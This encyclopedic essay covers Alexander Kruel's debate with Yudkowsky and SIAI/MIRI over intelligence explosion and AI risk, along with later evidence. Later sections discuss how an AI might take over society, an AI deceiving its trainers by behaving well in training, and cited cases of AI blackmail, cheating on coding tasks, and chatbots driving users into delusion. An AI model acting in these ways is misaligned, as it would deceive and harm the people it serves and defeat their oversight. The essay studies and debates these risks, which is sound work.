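# Alexander Kruel's critiques of the Singularity Institute's case for AI risk

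## Who Kruel was and what he was arguing against

Alexander Kruel is a German blogger who, between 2010 and 2014, publicly questioned the claim that a self-improving artificial intelligence was likely to destroy humanity. He criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research charity that based its work and its appeals for public donations on this claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, co-founded the institute in 2000, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In 2009 he also founded LessWrong, the online forum where most of the dispute took place and where Kruel posted as XiXiDu. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

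Kruel was a layman who described himself on LessWrong as neither a programmer nor a computer scientist. He was also something of a supporter at first. In the comments on his August 2010 post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, he told another donor that he was giving money too, then asked why it should go to this institute in particular. He wrote there that he did not want to discredit the institute, only to start a critical discussion for "non-expert, uneducated but concerned people" like himself.

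Some forum members held his lack of training against him, and one told him to study computer science before saying anything more about it. Kruel replied that if ignorance had led him into a mistake, he would expect someone to point it out with a technical argument, but he saw only informal ones. He had a point, since the institute made much of its case in essays and blog debates written in ordinary English, which any careful reader could check for gaps. His lack of training matters more where his objections depend on what algorithms can do.

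The institute was small enough for a few doubtful donors to matter. In early 2011 its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. One donor in Kruel's 2010 thread, who self-described as upper middle class, had covered more than 3 percent of that year's operating costs. Kruel was criticising the institute on its own forum, where its donors could read him. The institute maintained LessWrong and its salaried staff wrote much of the core content, according to its *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012).

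### The institute's case around 2010

The argument was scattered over many texts. Much of it was in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning and AI, and forum members often referred critics to them. As late as March 2012, a LessWrong member was still asking for the best short statement of the argument. In short, the institute held that artificial general intelligence is possible, that such an AI could improve itself explosively, that most of the goals it might have would make it dangerous, and that research on making it safe was therefore urgent.

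Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, defines it more strictly as a machine that performs any cognitive task at least as well as any human. One argument that AGI is possible starts from evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, can move only by steps that each help an organism to reproduce, and settled on the first workable design for a general intelligence. If such a crude process found one design, there are probably many others, some much better than the human brain, and engineers who can plan ahead should be able to reach them. Kruel summarised this argument in 2011 and said he agreed with it, but he questioned how large an advantage intelligence has over evolution when something really new has to be discovered.

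The next step in the argument is that an AGI could design AI, since that is itself intellectual work. It could improve its own design, then use the improved design to improve itself again, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each round makes the next one easier or faster, the AI might soon far exceed human ability. The institute called this an intelligence explosion, and LessWrong writers also call it "FOOM" or a hard takeoff. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the institute, placed the turning point at the moment programmers build an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. The institute opened its fundraising appeals with this idea. *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, from December 2010, told potential donors that intelligent systems designing still more sophisticated successors could transform the world.

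The argument depends largely on how fast AI improves. People could notice and correct small failures if it improved over decades, but they may get no second attempt if it goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in days or weeks. Yudkowsky had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts that began in 2008, and the exchange was one of the first things Yudkowsky told Kruel to read. Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected the posts in a book, along with the transcript of a 2011 live debate and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky.

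An AI whose abilities grew explosively would not be a threat if it wanted what people want. The institute argued that it almost certainly would not, unless somebody had worked out how to make it do so. Its standard illustration was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI would have reason to harm people even without hating them, because they and their cities are made of matter that could become paperclips, and because people might try to switch it off. An AI with nearly any other simple goal would have similar reasons to gain control of the world against human wishes, an outcome usually known as AI takeover. In his reply to Kruel, Yudkowsky wrote that most such predictions are really "antipredictions", meaning that they sound startling only to someone who has assumed, without noticing, that a machine's mind would resemble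 a human one. A donor in the same thread made the point with an analogy, writing that matter thrown together at random is more likely to form a useless clump than a new laptop.

In his 2011 essay, Kruel also agreed that an AGI would not care about humans unless its makers designed it to. He did not accept the next step in the argument, that it would by default try to seize everything within reach.

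The institute called an AI that reliably acts on human values a friendly AI. If somebody was going to build an AGI eventually, and an unfriendly one would be fatal, then the theory of friendly AI had to be ready first, and hardly anyone else was working on it. The case for donating rested on expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of seven billion people is worth as much as saving 7,000 people for certain. A charity that will probably fail can therefore still have the highest expected utility if the stakes are large enough and its chance of success is not too small. Yudkowsky told Kruel to discount the claims by however much he doubted them and then give everything to the charity with the highest expected utility for the next dollar.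 In the same reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he was busy with a book, would study mathematics for a year after that, and would then return to friendly AI research, "hopefully forever".

Kruel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the argument was conjunctive or disjunctive, terms that recur throughout the dispute. A conjunctive case needs every one of several claims to be true, while a disjunctive case needs only one of several routes to work. If five independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If five independent routes to an outcome each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Yudkowsky said that the intelligence explosion was the conclusion of many disjunctive lines of reasoning, while Kruel called the case strongly conjunctive. Each description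 fits part of the case. There may well be several routes to an intelligence explosion, but a donor deciding whether to give needs the claims about AGI, the explosion, the dangerous goals and the usefulness of the institute's research all to be true.

### The chronology

In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, his first long critique, Kruel asked what evidence, beyond internal consistency, supported the institute's claims. The critique had drawn more than 500 comments by January 2011.

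Over the following year Kruel moved to his own blog and went from asking for evidence to making his own objections. In November 2011 he condensed several of these blog posts into an essay for LessWrong. Its original title, preserved in the web address, seems to have been *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*. A commenter congratulated him on being "the first in our tribe to dissent" and remarked that he seemed to dispute the risk's rank among other risks more than the risk itself, so a title calling it a low-priority global risk would suit the piece better. The essay is now titled *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which is more accurate because Kruel was arguing about probability and priority, not claiming that dangerous AI was impossible.

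*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* followed in March 2012, in answer to the forum member who had asked for a compact statement of the argument. It is Kruel's most systematic work on the subject. He divided the case into nine numbered premises, five needed for an intelligence explosion and four more for the institute to be the best use of a donor's money, and raised doubts about them one by one. He called the essay an informal post and said he wrote it because nobody else seemed willing to examine the topic as a whole. From 2011 to 2013 he also interviewed 37 AI researchers and other experts, and the essay draws on his exchange with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. By August 2012 he had written enough criticism to keep an index of it.

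### How the dispute ended

By 2014 the argument had become personal on both sides. In November Kruel posted *Breaking the vicious cycle* on LessWrong. He wrote that he wanted to stop, and that he had probably misrepresented people, though never deliberately, and did not want to leave the errors standing. He offered to add a reply approved by MIRI, whatever its length or content, to the top of any post on his blog that MIRI chose.

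MIRI did not take up the offer. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its director, was not sure that MIRI wanted to make counterclaims on Kruel's blog, and wished that Kruel had been as consistently constructive as many of its other critics. He described the criticism as an "uneven mix" of fairly reasonable points, deliberate straw men and largely irrelevant character assassination. His example of a straw man was Kruel's claim that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a tautology. The charge of character assassination referred to a page of embarrassing quotations from Yudkowsky, some of which, Muehlhauser said, dated from when Yudkowsky was 16. Kruel had defended the page by saying that only two of its quotations were older than 2004 and that the worst were recent. He now deleted it, along with a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and apologised for both as needlessly offensive.

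Yudkowsky offered Kruel two options. Kruel could put a header on all his blog posts saying that he regretted them, that Yudkowsky was a decent and honest person, and that one-sided quotation can make anybody look terrible, and Yudkowsky would then give him a fresh start. Or Kruel could delete his site, withdraw from all related discussions and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky again, and Yudkowsky would stay silent about him in return. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would keep describing him, whenever his name came up, as a man with a one-sided vendetta.

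Kruel did not fully accept either option. He would not delete his homepage, which he had kept since 2001, and the header would have made no sense on its photography and mathematics posts. He removed many more posts, edited others to remove mentions of Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong, and put a slightly altered version of the statement on his "about" page. He promised to add nothing negative to future discussions, but reserved the right to link to outside evaluations of MIRI without comment. Yudkowsky had no time to check the changes, but accepted them as a possible sign of good faith and promised not to speak ill of Kruel unless new evidence turned up.

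Kruel apologised for giving offence and for quoting selectively, but he did not withdraw his objections to the intelligence explosion. He told Yudkowsky that he objected to being portrayed as malicious or as a liar, not to having his arguments called wrong. According to one account, the quotations had done some damage outside the forum. A philosophy doctoral student wrote in the thread that colleagues had advised against citing Yudkowsky after searching for his name online, and that working around this had taken a month or two. The student later attributed part of the delay to other causes.

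After the clean-up, Kruel's main LessWrong essays survive with many of the replies, but his blog survives only in part. Anyone who wants the deleted posts has to look for copies in the Internet Archive, which Kruel himself cited as proof of what the site had contained over the years. A commenter noticed that Kruel had also edited posts to replace the names of Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong with "AI risk advocates", and thought the result more disingenuous than the original. The change makes the posts harder to use, because an objection to something one person wrote now reads like an objection to a whole field.

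Even some of the LessWrong texts have been revised. Kruel edited the 2010 post in January 2011 without changing its conclusions, and asked readers to keep this in mind when reading the older comments. Yudkowsky's long reply was to the earlier version. In it, he corrects Kruel's use of "grey goo" and tells him that exponentials are the futurist Ray Kurzweil's subject, but neither topic appears in the current post.

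## Whether the evidence justified belief and donations

In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), Kruel hardly disputed any single step of the institute's argument, but he objected that the steps supported only one another. The post describes a framework of estimates resting on other estimates, which he wrote would be called a castle in the air in German. He gave little weight to the argument's consistency, because good fiction is consistent too. As an example, he used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He granted that it might be the only sensible interpretation, but he thought it too weak to build on without separate evidence. He likewise considered superhuman AI a fair speculation that people were using as a foundation for further conclusions.

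He also said that no outsider had reviewed the argument and that people who knew far more than he did seemed calm. He asked why Hanson, Kurzweil, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not using all their influence to warn the public, or at least signalling support. A commenter pointed out that Vinge was a poor example because he had written that superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

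Yudkowsky answered almost line by line. He told Kruel to discount the claims by his doubts and then act, and warned him against holding back because the odds are unclear. He called this ambiguity aversion, a bias that leads people into inconsistent choices. He also said that suspending judgment was not a realistic policy. He suggested that Kruel picture one future in which AIs never improve explosively and another in which they do, and ask which makes more sense. He also asked whether Kruel had "better data from somewhere else."

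As for peer review, scientists don't read very long arguments from outsiders because they gain no prestige by doing so. Yudkowsky attributed the experts' silence to bystander apathy and pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He added that good reasoning is rare and a single mistake can derail it.

Yudkowsky also thought Kruel had misunderstood the claim. Kruel had originally written "exponential evolving superhuman AI", a phrase that survives as a quotation in *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a LessWrong post from the same month. Yudkowsky replied that the process should be faster than exponential and has nothing to do with natural selection. He said Kruel had mistaken the conclusion of many separate lines of reasoning for an unsupported premise, and referred him six times to the debate with Hanson. This was an odd way to settle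 the matter, since the debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, had not persuaded Hanson.

In his rejoinder Kruel asked, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" He wanted to see the calculation of somebody at the institute who was already convinced. If a stranger told him that a particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world, he would ask where the number came from and what unconnected experts thought, and he would not accept "do you have better data than me?" as an answer. He also questioned the appeal to antipredictions. Refuting a bad reason for expecting safety lowers confidence in safety but does not by itself justify a high estimate of danger.

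One commenter thought Kruel was asking for the impossible, since nobody can run an experiment on destroying the world. The commenter wrote that evidence also includes reasoning from known physics, and that no one is entitled to observations of machines that do not exist yet. Another commenter cited the chess program Rybka, which had a rating of 3265 against Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851, a wider gap than the one between Kasparov and a new grandmaster. Kruel said that this came closer to evidence than anything earlier in the thread. He then asked the institute's supporters for a list of their main propositions, with references for each.

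Yudkowsky was right about how to use a probability, but his reply did not give one, and Kruel's request for a list was ordinary. The institute later came close to admitting this. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique, and Muehlhauser responded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

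### The empty sky

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel offered one piece of data himself, the Fermi paradox. The universe is vast and old but shows no sign of other civilisations. He argued that if life is not unique to Earth, some civilisations should have built AI before humans, and a paperclip maximizer that consumed everything within reach ought to be visible from far away. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, so unfriendly AI may not be the danger that most deserves worry. He called this the only empirical check available to anyone not building an AGI.

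The inference depends on how many civilisations within view reached AGI long enough ago for their light to have arrived, which nobody knows. If there were N of them, and each had a chance p of producing a visible, expanding AI, the probability of an empty sky is (1 − p)^N. With ten civilisations and p at one half, that probability is about one in a thousand, so an empty sky would be strong evidence that p is lower. With no such civilisations, the probability is 1 whatever the value of p, so an empty sky is no evidence about AI. Kruel assumed that life is common, which corresponds to the first case.

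Even if other civilisations are common, the observation does not distinguish dangerous AI from safe AI. A friendly AI helping its makers settle the galaxy would probably be visible too, while an AI that killed its makers and stayed at home would not. Observers are also a biased sample, because an AI spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of it and leave nobody to observe it in the places it had reached. Still, if civilisations are common and AIs usually expand, something must stop most civilisations before they build one, and that earlier danger may deserve more attention. Kruel was only ranking risks, so this weaker argument can still support his conclusion.

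### The nine premises

In 2012 Kruel wrote the list that he had asked the institute for. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* starts with five premises for an intelligence explosion:

- P1: Fast, dangerous recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
- P2: It is physically possible.
- P3: It is economically feasible.
- P4: It is what happens by default when somebody creates an AGI.
- P5: Humans will develop AGI quickly, with no long period of gradual progress.

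Four more concern the charity, on the assumption that the first five are true:

- P6: The institute can solve the problem of friendly AI.
- P7: Its work does not increase the risks from AI.
- P8: Its work does not make outcomes worse than extinction more likely.
- P9: It makes sense to support the institute now.

Kruel wrote the probability of an intelligence explosion as P(FOOM) = P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5), where ∧ means "and", and combined the four charity premises the same way. Whether this is a sound way to combine premises doesn't depend on whether P1 to P5 are true.

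Kruel put no numbers into the formula. Its five premises are not all independent. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so if P3 is true, P1 and P2 are too. The three together are therefore exactly as probable as P3 alone. If a reader gives each premise a probability of 0.5 and treats P3, P4 and P5 as independent, the result is 0.5³, or 0.125. Treating all five as independent would give 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, a quarter of that.

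Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, showed in a comment on the post that splitting premises can lower a theory's probability even when nobody has learned anything new. If someone insists on never being more than 99 percent sure of any premise, a theory with two premises can reach 98 percent at most. Splitting each premise into three finer ones lowers that ceiling to 94 percent. Kruel conceded that he had been "simply wrong" to double-count. He had meant that each premise brings an additional penalty, which another commenter expressed as the probability of P1, times that of P2 given P1, times that of P3 given both, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities this way is legitimate. A reader who thinks that each step has only an even chance once the earlier steps are granted gets 0.03 again, but must believe that P3 taken alone has a probability of 0.125.

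Another commenter argued that some of the premises were unnecessary. An explosion could happen without being the default outcome, so the argument doesn't need P4, and it could happen a thousand years from now, so the argument doesn't need P5. The objection to P5 works only if "quickly" means "soon", but Kruel meant mainly that AGI might arrive too gradually for any explosion, and that possibility does count against the institute's scenario. The same commenter noticed that P9 is the conclusion of the charity argument, so including it as a premise only makes the list longer.

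One commenter objected that Kruel had focused on recursive self-improvement and ignored other ways an AI could pull ahead suddenly. A few crucial improvements might give it a large lead even if progress then stopped. If far more computing hardware exists than one AI needs, it could enlarge itself or run a society of copies. Processors faster than neurons might let it follow much longer chains of inference than people can. If each of these three routes has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. They are not fully independent, since all of them require somebody to build an AGI first. If either all of them worked or none did, the chance would be only 0.1.

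Someone guessing the probabilities can therefore reach 0.03 or 0.27 largely by choosing how to divide the question, which is a good reason to distrust both figures. In 2010, a reader raised a similar challenge, asking Yudkowsky whether every step in the argument was so nearly certain that the product of their probabilities was too. He replied that the positive arguments were simple and that most of the length went into rebutting objections. That would reduce the number of steps, but a donor still would not know how strong the remaining ones are.

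In a later exchange, a commenter who had formerly worked for MIRI complained that Kruel kept assuming one narrow scenario. Kruel had asked how an AI with few resources could run a large conspiracy without making a suspicious mistake. The commenter answered that the first six AIs to try might be caught, and the seventh might learn from their errors. Alternatively, a company with enormous resources, like Google, might build the AI, or the AI might work hard, sell its services and grow rich. The commenter added that gradual progress did not guarantee safety either, since nuclear engineering had developed gradually before Chernobyl.

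Kruel replied that he criticised the narrow scenario because it was MIRI's. He did not dispute AI risks that required no intelligence explosion, and had not been aware that MIRI worked on any. This is a fair answer to an organisation that raised money by warning of an intelligence explosion, but it does not support concluding from his nine premises that AI in general is safe.

### What a donation would change

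Kruel had never objected to giving everything to one charity. He wrote in 2010 that if there were a hundred babies and only enough food for ten, nobody should divide the food among all of them, but he wanted to know whether the babies were real or only puppets.

In the 2012 essay he added that even a real danger can be a bad choice of what to work on. Suppose that unfriendly AI has a 60 percent chance of wiping out humanity and some other risk has a 10 percent chance. Avoiding extinction is worth the same in either case, so the smaller risk is the better choice if the chance of solving friendly AI is less than a sixth of the chance of solving the other problem. If the other problem has a 60 percent chance of being solved, friendly AI needs at least a 10 percent chance to compete. Kruel thought that people could easily underestimate the difficulty of friendly AI by that much, since it contained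 unsolved problems of its own.

The arithmetic is correct, but A and B are the chances of solving each problem at all, and a donor needs to know how much one more donation would change them. Yudkowsky had told Kruel in 2010 to compare charities by what the next dollar achieves. As a hypothetical example, a gift of $5,000 would have added 1 percent to the institute's budget of about $500,000 a year. If doubling that budget would raise A from 5 to 6 percent, the gift raises A by about 0.0001, which is worth 0.00006x at a risk of 60 percent. If the other field spends $500 million a year and doubling this would raise B from 80 to 90 percent, the same gift raises B by 0.000001, which is worth 0.0000001x at a risk of 10 percent. The gift is therefore worth 600 times as much at the institute, even though Kruel's inequality strongly favors the other field, since 5 percent is far below a sixth of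 80 percent.

This helps the institute only if its work had some effect and the effect was good. P7 and P8 are therefore the most useful of the charity premises. Kruel worried that research on friendly AI would produce knowledge that made any AGI easier to build, and that the institute could not protect its findings from spies. He also worried that a nearly friendly AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions. One donor in the 2010 thread had already conceded that gifts to the institute probably contributed something to unfriendly AI, though more to friendly AI. A commenter on the 2012 essay objected that P7 and P8 set too high a standard, because a charity may increase some risks if its expected benefits outweigh them. The commenter suggested making the comparison explicit with a tenth premise, that no other charity offers more expected value for an additional donation.

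Kruel called this problem "incredibly mathy" and was glad to leave it to people like Karnofsky. He feared that when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities tiny, estimates are too uncertain to give an answer. The extreme case is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. Yudkowsky had written that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and Kruel said he felt the same about giving to the institute. Many of the institute's supporters did not think the probability was tiny, which weakens the comparison. Kruel would still give researchers of existential risk, including the institute, a share if he could divide the world's resources, but if he could fund only one cause, he would choose another.

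### Whether a critic must read the Sequences

Scott Alexander, a future psychiatrist who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, responded to the essay by asking whether Kruel had read the Sequences. Kruel had read perhaps 30 of the several hundred posts. He said that reading the rest would take him half a year and that he would rather improve his mathematics. He asked why having read the Sequences should be the cutoff, and why LessWrong did not also exclude everyone who could not follow the mathematical theories of ideal AI.

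Alexander said that it would be rude to shut Kruel out, but that somebody who has not read the strongest arguments for a view is less likely to be right in rejecting it. He admitted that he did not know whether the situation was more like a believer unfairly telling an atheist to read every theologian since Augustine, or a neurosurgeon fairly ignoring advice from someone with no medical training. He had started out with roughly Kruel's opinion, and the Sequences had changed his mind.

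Kruel asked Alexander which posts had convinced him. Alexander looked through the list and was surprised to find none that seemed to argue for the conclusion directly. He said perhaps he had noticed that the writer was very clever and believed it, or perhaps his whole outlook had shifted gradually. He suggested the debate with Hanson and two other sets of posts as a start. His candid answer helped Kruel's case, because a reader can hardly be at fault for missing an argument that a convert cannot find. The comparison with surgery is also incomplete, because a patient can look at a surgeon's results without reading any textbooks. The institute had no comparable record, so its case depended entirely on its arguments.

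Kruel's statistics were less convincing. In a LessWrong survey, 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5 percent considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome existential risk. These figures do not show how those readers answered the question about risk, and a person may rank another danger first and still take AI seriously. His list of well-read dissenters, which included Hanson, Karnofsky, the mathematician John Baez and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, was better evidence.

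Alexander put the chance at "maybe 50%" that unfriendly AI would seriously damage or destroy civilisation within a few centuries if nobody did much to stop it, though he said he was not sure. If an asteroid had the same chance of hitting Earth, he would be shaking people and asking why they were not building deflectors. Kruel agreed that 50 percent would justify devoting a large part of the world's resources to the problem. But he replied that a lack of evidence either way did not make the odds even, and that anyone who reasoned like that would end up favouring whichever speculation had the highest stakes. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and Kruel wanted a comparable calculation for AI.

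### The demand for evidence in 2025

Critics were still making much the same complaint 15 years after Kruel's first post. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize and mention at the outset that their work has itself been accused of endangering the world. They object that the book's chapter on why AIs would have alien motives relies on an 800-word dialogue between two extraterrestrials and vignettes about an invented company, and offers almost no experimental evidence.

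Their standard is more exact than Kruel's was in 2010. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and they call it unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Without predictions about weaker systems, they argue, good behaviour never counts against the theory, because the AI may always be pretending. The same suspicion could be raised about any person who behaves well.

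A commenter replied that some dangers should appear only in very capable systems. If a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers by behaving well in training, a future AI might work it out too, even if present models cannot. The commenter called it silly to cite a lack of empirical evidence in reply to an argument showing that a future system would bring certain risks. But a logical argument depends on its premises, and researchers can test some of those on existing models. For example, they can test whether training produces the goals the trainers intended.

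Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing models in an online appendix, evidence that Kruel and Yudkowsky did not have when they disagreed in 2010. Their cases include an AI that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and so supports a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. Another commenter thought the distinction mattered little, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

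## Whether an AI could improve itself explosively, take over and want to

Kruel also had his own reasons for doubting the scenario: an AI might not be able to improve itself fast enough, people would notice if it tried to take over, and it would probably have no reason to try. There was hardly any evidence to check these claims against when he made them in 2011 and 2012, but AI companies and outside evaluators have since produced some evidence on all three.

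### Whether intelligence speeds up its own growth

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight used to find "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody knows are possible. A brighter light reaches farther, but the remaining discoveries may also lie farther apart. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance between discoveries, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that it would.

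Suppose each improvement makes an AI g times as fast at research, and each new improvement takes d times as much work as the one before. Each improvement then takes d/g times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, d is 1.5 and g is 2, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and the whole infinite series would take 48 months if physical limits did not stop it first. If d is 3 and g is still 2, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. The institute expected something like the first case, but Kruel argued that nobody knew which one applied.

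He leaned towards the second because he thought discovery depended heavily on luck. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, studied fractals without knowing that film-makers would use them to draw landscapes. Kruel argued that a society makes such discoveries because many people with different aims explore ideas with no obvious use, and that an AI with one simple goal would not do this. Experiments also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. He doubted that a chimpanzee's brain running a million times faster would reach human intelligence, and asked why a human-level mind should do any better at reaching the next level. He also wondered whether intelligence could usefully work on itself at all, since many people cannot grasp the complexity of a worm's brain.

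Some commenters thought Kruel overstated the role of luck. One wrote that a calculator can reach the ten-billionth digit of pi by sheer persistence, but an intelligent one looks for a quicker method. Another observed that innovation increases with the number of scientists, their ability and the time they have, all of which AI could multiply. A third answered that some universities now have more scientists than there were at any point in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as important as evolution don't appear any more often. That is a fair example of diminishing returns, but the effect of adding more minds of the same kind may not be a good guide to the effect of adding better ones.

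Kruel also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess "starting with nothing but the rules". A commenter suggested letting two copies of a simple learning program train each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero did much the same in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. This answers Kruel's question, but it is weaker evidence about explosive self-improvement, because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything to happen in the world, and because DeepMind's engineers, not AlphaZero, designed the learning method.

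One commenter raised a more technical doubt, noting that designing better hardware and software often involves problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. Laying out a circuit board, for example, involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of points. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. If the conjecture holds in a strong enough form, the commenter argued, self-improvement could soon require a great deal of computation. But the commenter acknowledged that the theory describes how running time grows with the size of a problem, so the actual times might be tolerable, and that the cases that come up in practice might be easier than the worst ones. Someone else pointed out that hardware and software had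 been improving quickly anyway.

One precise version of that "strong sense" is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation found by its AI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted its own. The argument for a computational cap has therefore lost one of its main supports. But P versus NP is still open, and a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still be impractical. If a problem of size n took 2^√n steps, a problem of size 10,000 would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even so, engineers may not need exact solutions, since a circuit within a few percent of the best possible one is usually good enough.

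How Anthropic got its result is a bigger problem for Kruel than the result itself. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, which is a real conceptual discovery in the field that was supposed to hold AI back. But the discovery needed no laboratory, so Kruel's point about slow experiments still stands for much of science.

Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research has to come largely from inside AI companies. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of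 it.

In November METR published its own assessment of research at Anthropic, based on internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the assessment answers much of Kruel's question about whether intelligence can work on itself. In the terms used above, g is greater than 1, but nobody has a comparable estimate of d.

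In an explosion, the pace of progress would keep increasing rather than double once. METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, reported that for models released in 2024 and 2025 the horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months in the original estimate. The post warned that the tasks were all coding tasks, which AI companies concentrate on, but a broader index of AI ability had sped up by a similar factor. In November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, but the doubling time has shortened once, and the November figure gives no sign that it is shortening again.

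### Whether an AI could take over unnoticed

Kruel doubted that superior intelligence would be enough to defeat humanity. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he imagined sending 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists back in time to destroy the Roman Empire. The experts stand for an AI's initial resources, their knowledge for whatever it could work out by thinking, and Rome for present-day society. Kruel thought they would lose even if each of them had a machine gun, because the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out. Knowing how to make more would not help them much without the industry to do it, and he wrote that it takes a whole technological civilisation to produce a smartphone.

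The first reply read, in full, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards..." Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly that many men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Another commenter objected that Rome had more soldiers than the Aztecs, comparatively better technology and a more diverse society. The Spaniards could climb a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder, but they could not have built a tank. Somebody who enslaved the entire continent would still need perhaps a century to make anything like a computer, and the Romans would have that long to intervene. One of Kruel's opponents answered that an AI might have thousands of years of subjective time in which to plan. A further commenter pointed out that most of that century would go to mining, building and testing, which faster thinking does not shorten very much.

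Cortés won with 530 men, many thousands of local allies, and the help of smallpox, which killed a large part of the population. The smallpox weakens the comparison because it had nothing to do with intelligence, but the allies strengthen it because they show that a small group does not have to build an industry or an army if it can get other people to lend theirs.

Scott Alexander turned the analogy into a contest the next day. He thought it was unfair to AI, because modern people have more knowledge than the Romans but not much more raw intelligence, and because a high-tech society offers a clever attacker more opportunities than Rome did, such as nuclear launch systems to hack. So he proposed it as an upper bound on how hard a takeover might be. Each contestant would arrive in 1 AD without Roman citizenship but with all human knowledge as of 2012, and would have to take over the empire.

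One contestant planned to buy a farm in Spain, get rich with fertiliser and better ploughs, and then arm a private force. Critics replied that the provincial governor would notice a secret workshop full of metalsmiths, and that rivals would copy a pulley as soon as they saw one. Others wanted to sell penicillin to the rich, or to befriend the future emperor Tiberius during his exile on Rhodes and persuade him to name them his heir. Several of these plans relied on knowledge of the future, which an AI would not have. The more believable plans depended on being useful to powerful Romans, so running out of ammunition hardly mattered. They also took years, which fits Kruel's view better than the institute's.

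Kruel also argued that without nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that could assemble almost anything molecule by molecule, an AI would have to buy shares in chip manufacturers, hire people and wait for factories. It would need resources to become more intelligent, but would have to get them with the intelligence it already had. It could not build a new Intel or Apple within a few years without its creators noticing. Kruel said that for the AI to invent nanotechnology would be one more unlikely step, and that nanotechnology powerful enough for the purpose could wipe out humanity without any AI.

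A commenter thought that an AI with a convincing business plan could borrow much of what it needed. AI has not had to trick anyone, because companies expect to profit from building data centres for it at their own expense and giving AI agents access to their systems. Kruel was right that an AI would depend on human industry, as AI still does, but he assumed that it would have to get that help in secret.

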